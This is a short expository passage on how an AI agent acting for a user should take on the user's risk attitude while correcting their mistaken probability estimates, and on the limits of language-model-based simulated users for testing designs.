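An AI that acts for a user should copy the user's attitude to risk when the user bears the consequences, but it doesn't need to copy their arithmetic mistakes or false beliefs about the odds. If the person who thinks the $20 ticket wins 40% of the time is risk neutral, the AI should be risk neutral too, but use the true probability of 50%.

Copying people's mistakes is useful when the aim is to predict their behaviour. A designer might use simulated users to test whether a warning is confusing or whether people will abandon a plan halfway. Simulated users who never misread the odds would make a poor tool look safe. Simulated users also need to vary as much as real ones do. Language models' risk attitudes cover a narrower range than people's, so simulated users based on a few models could miss the very cautious and very bold people whom the advice might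 serve worst.
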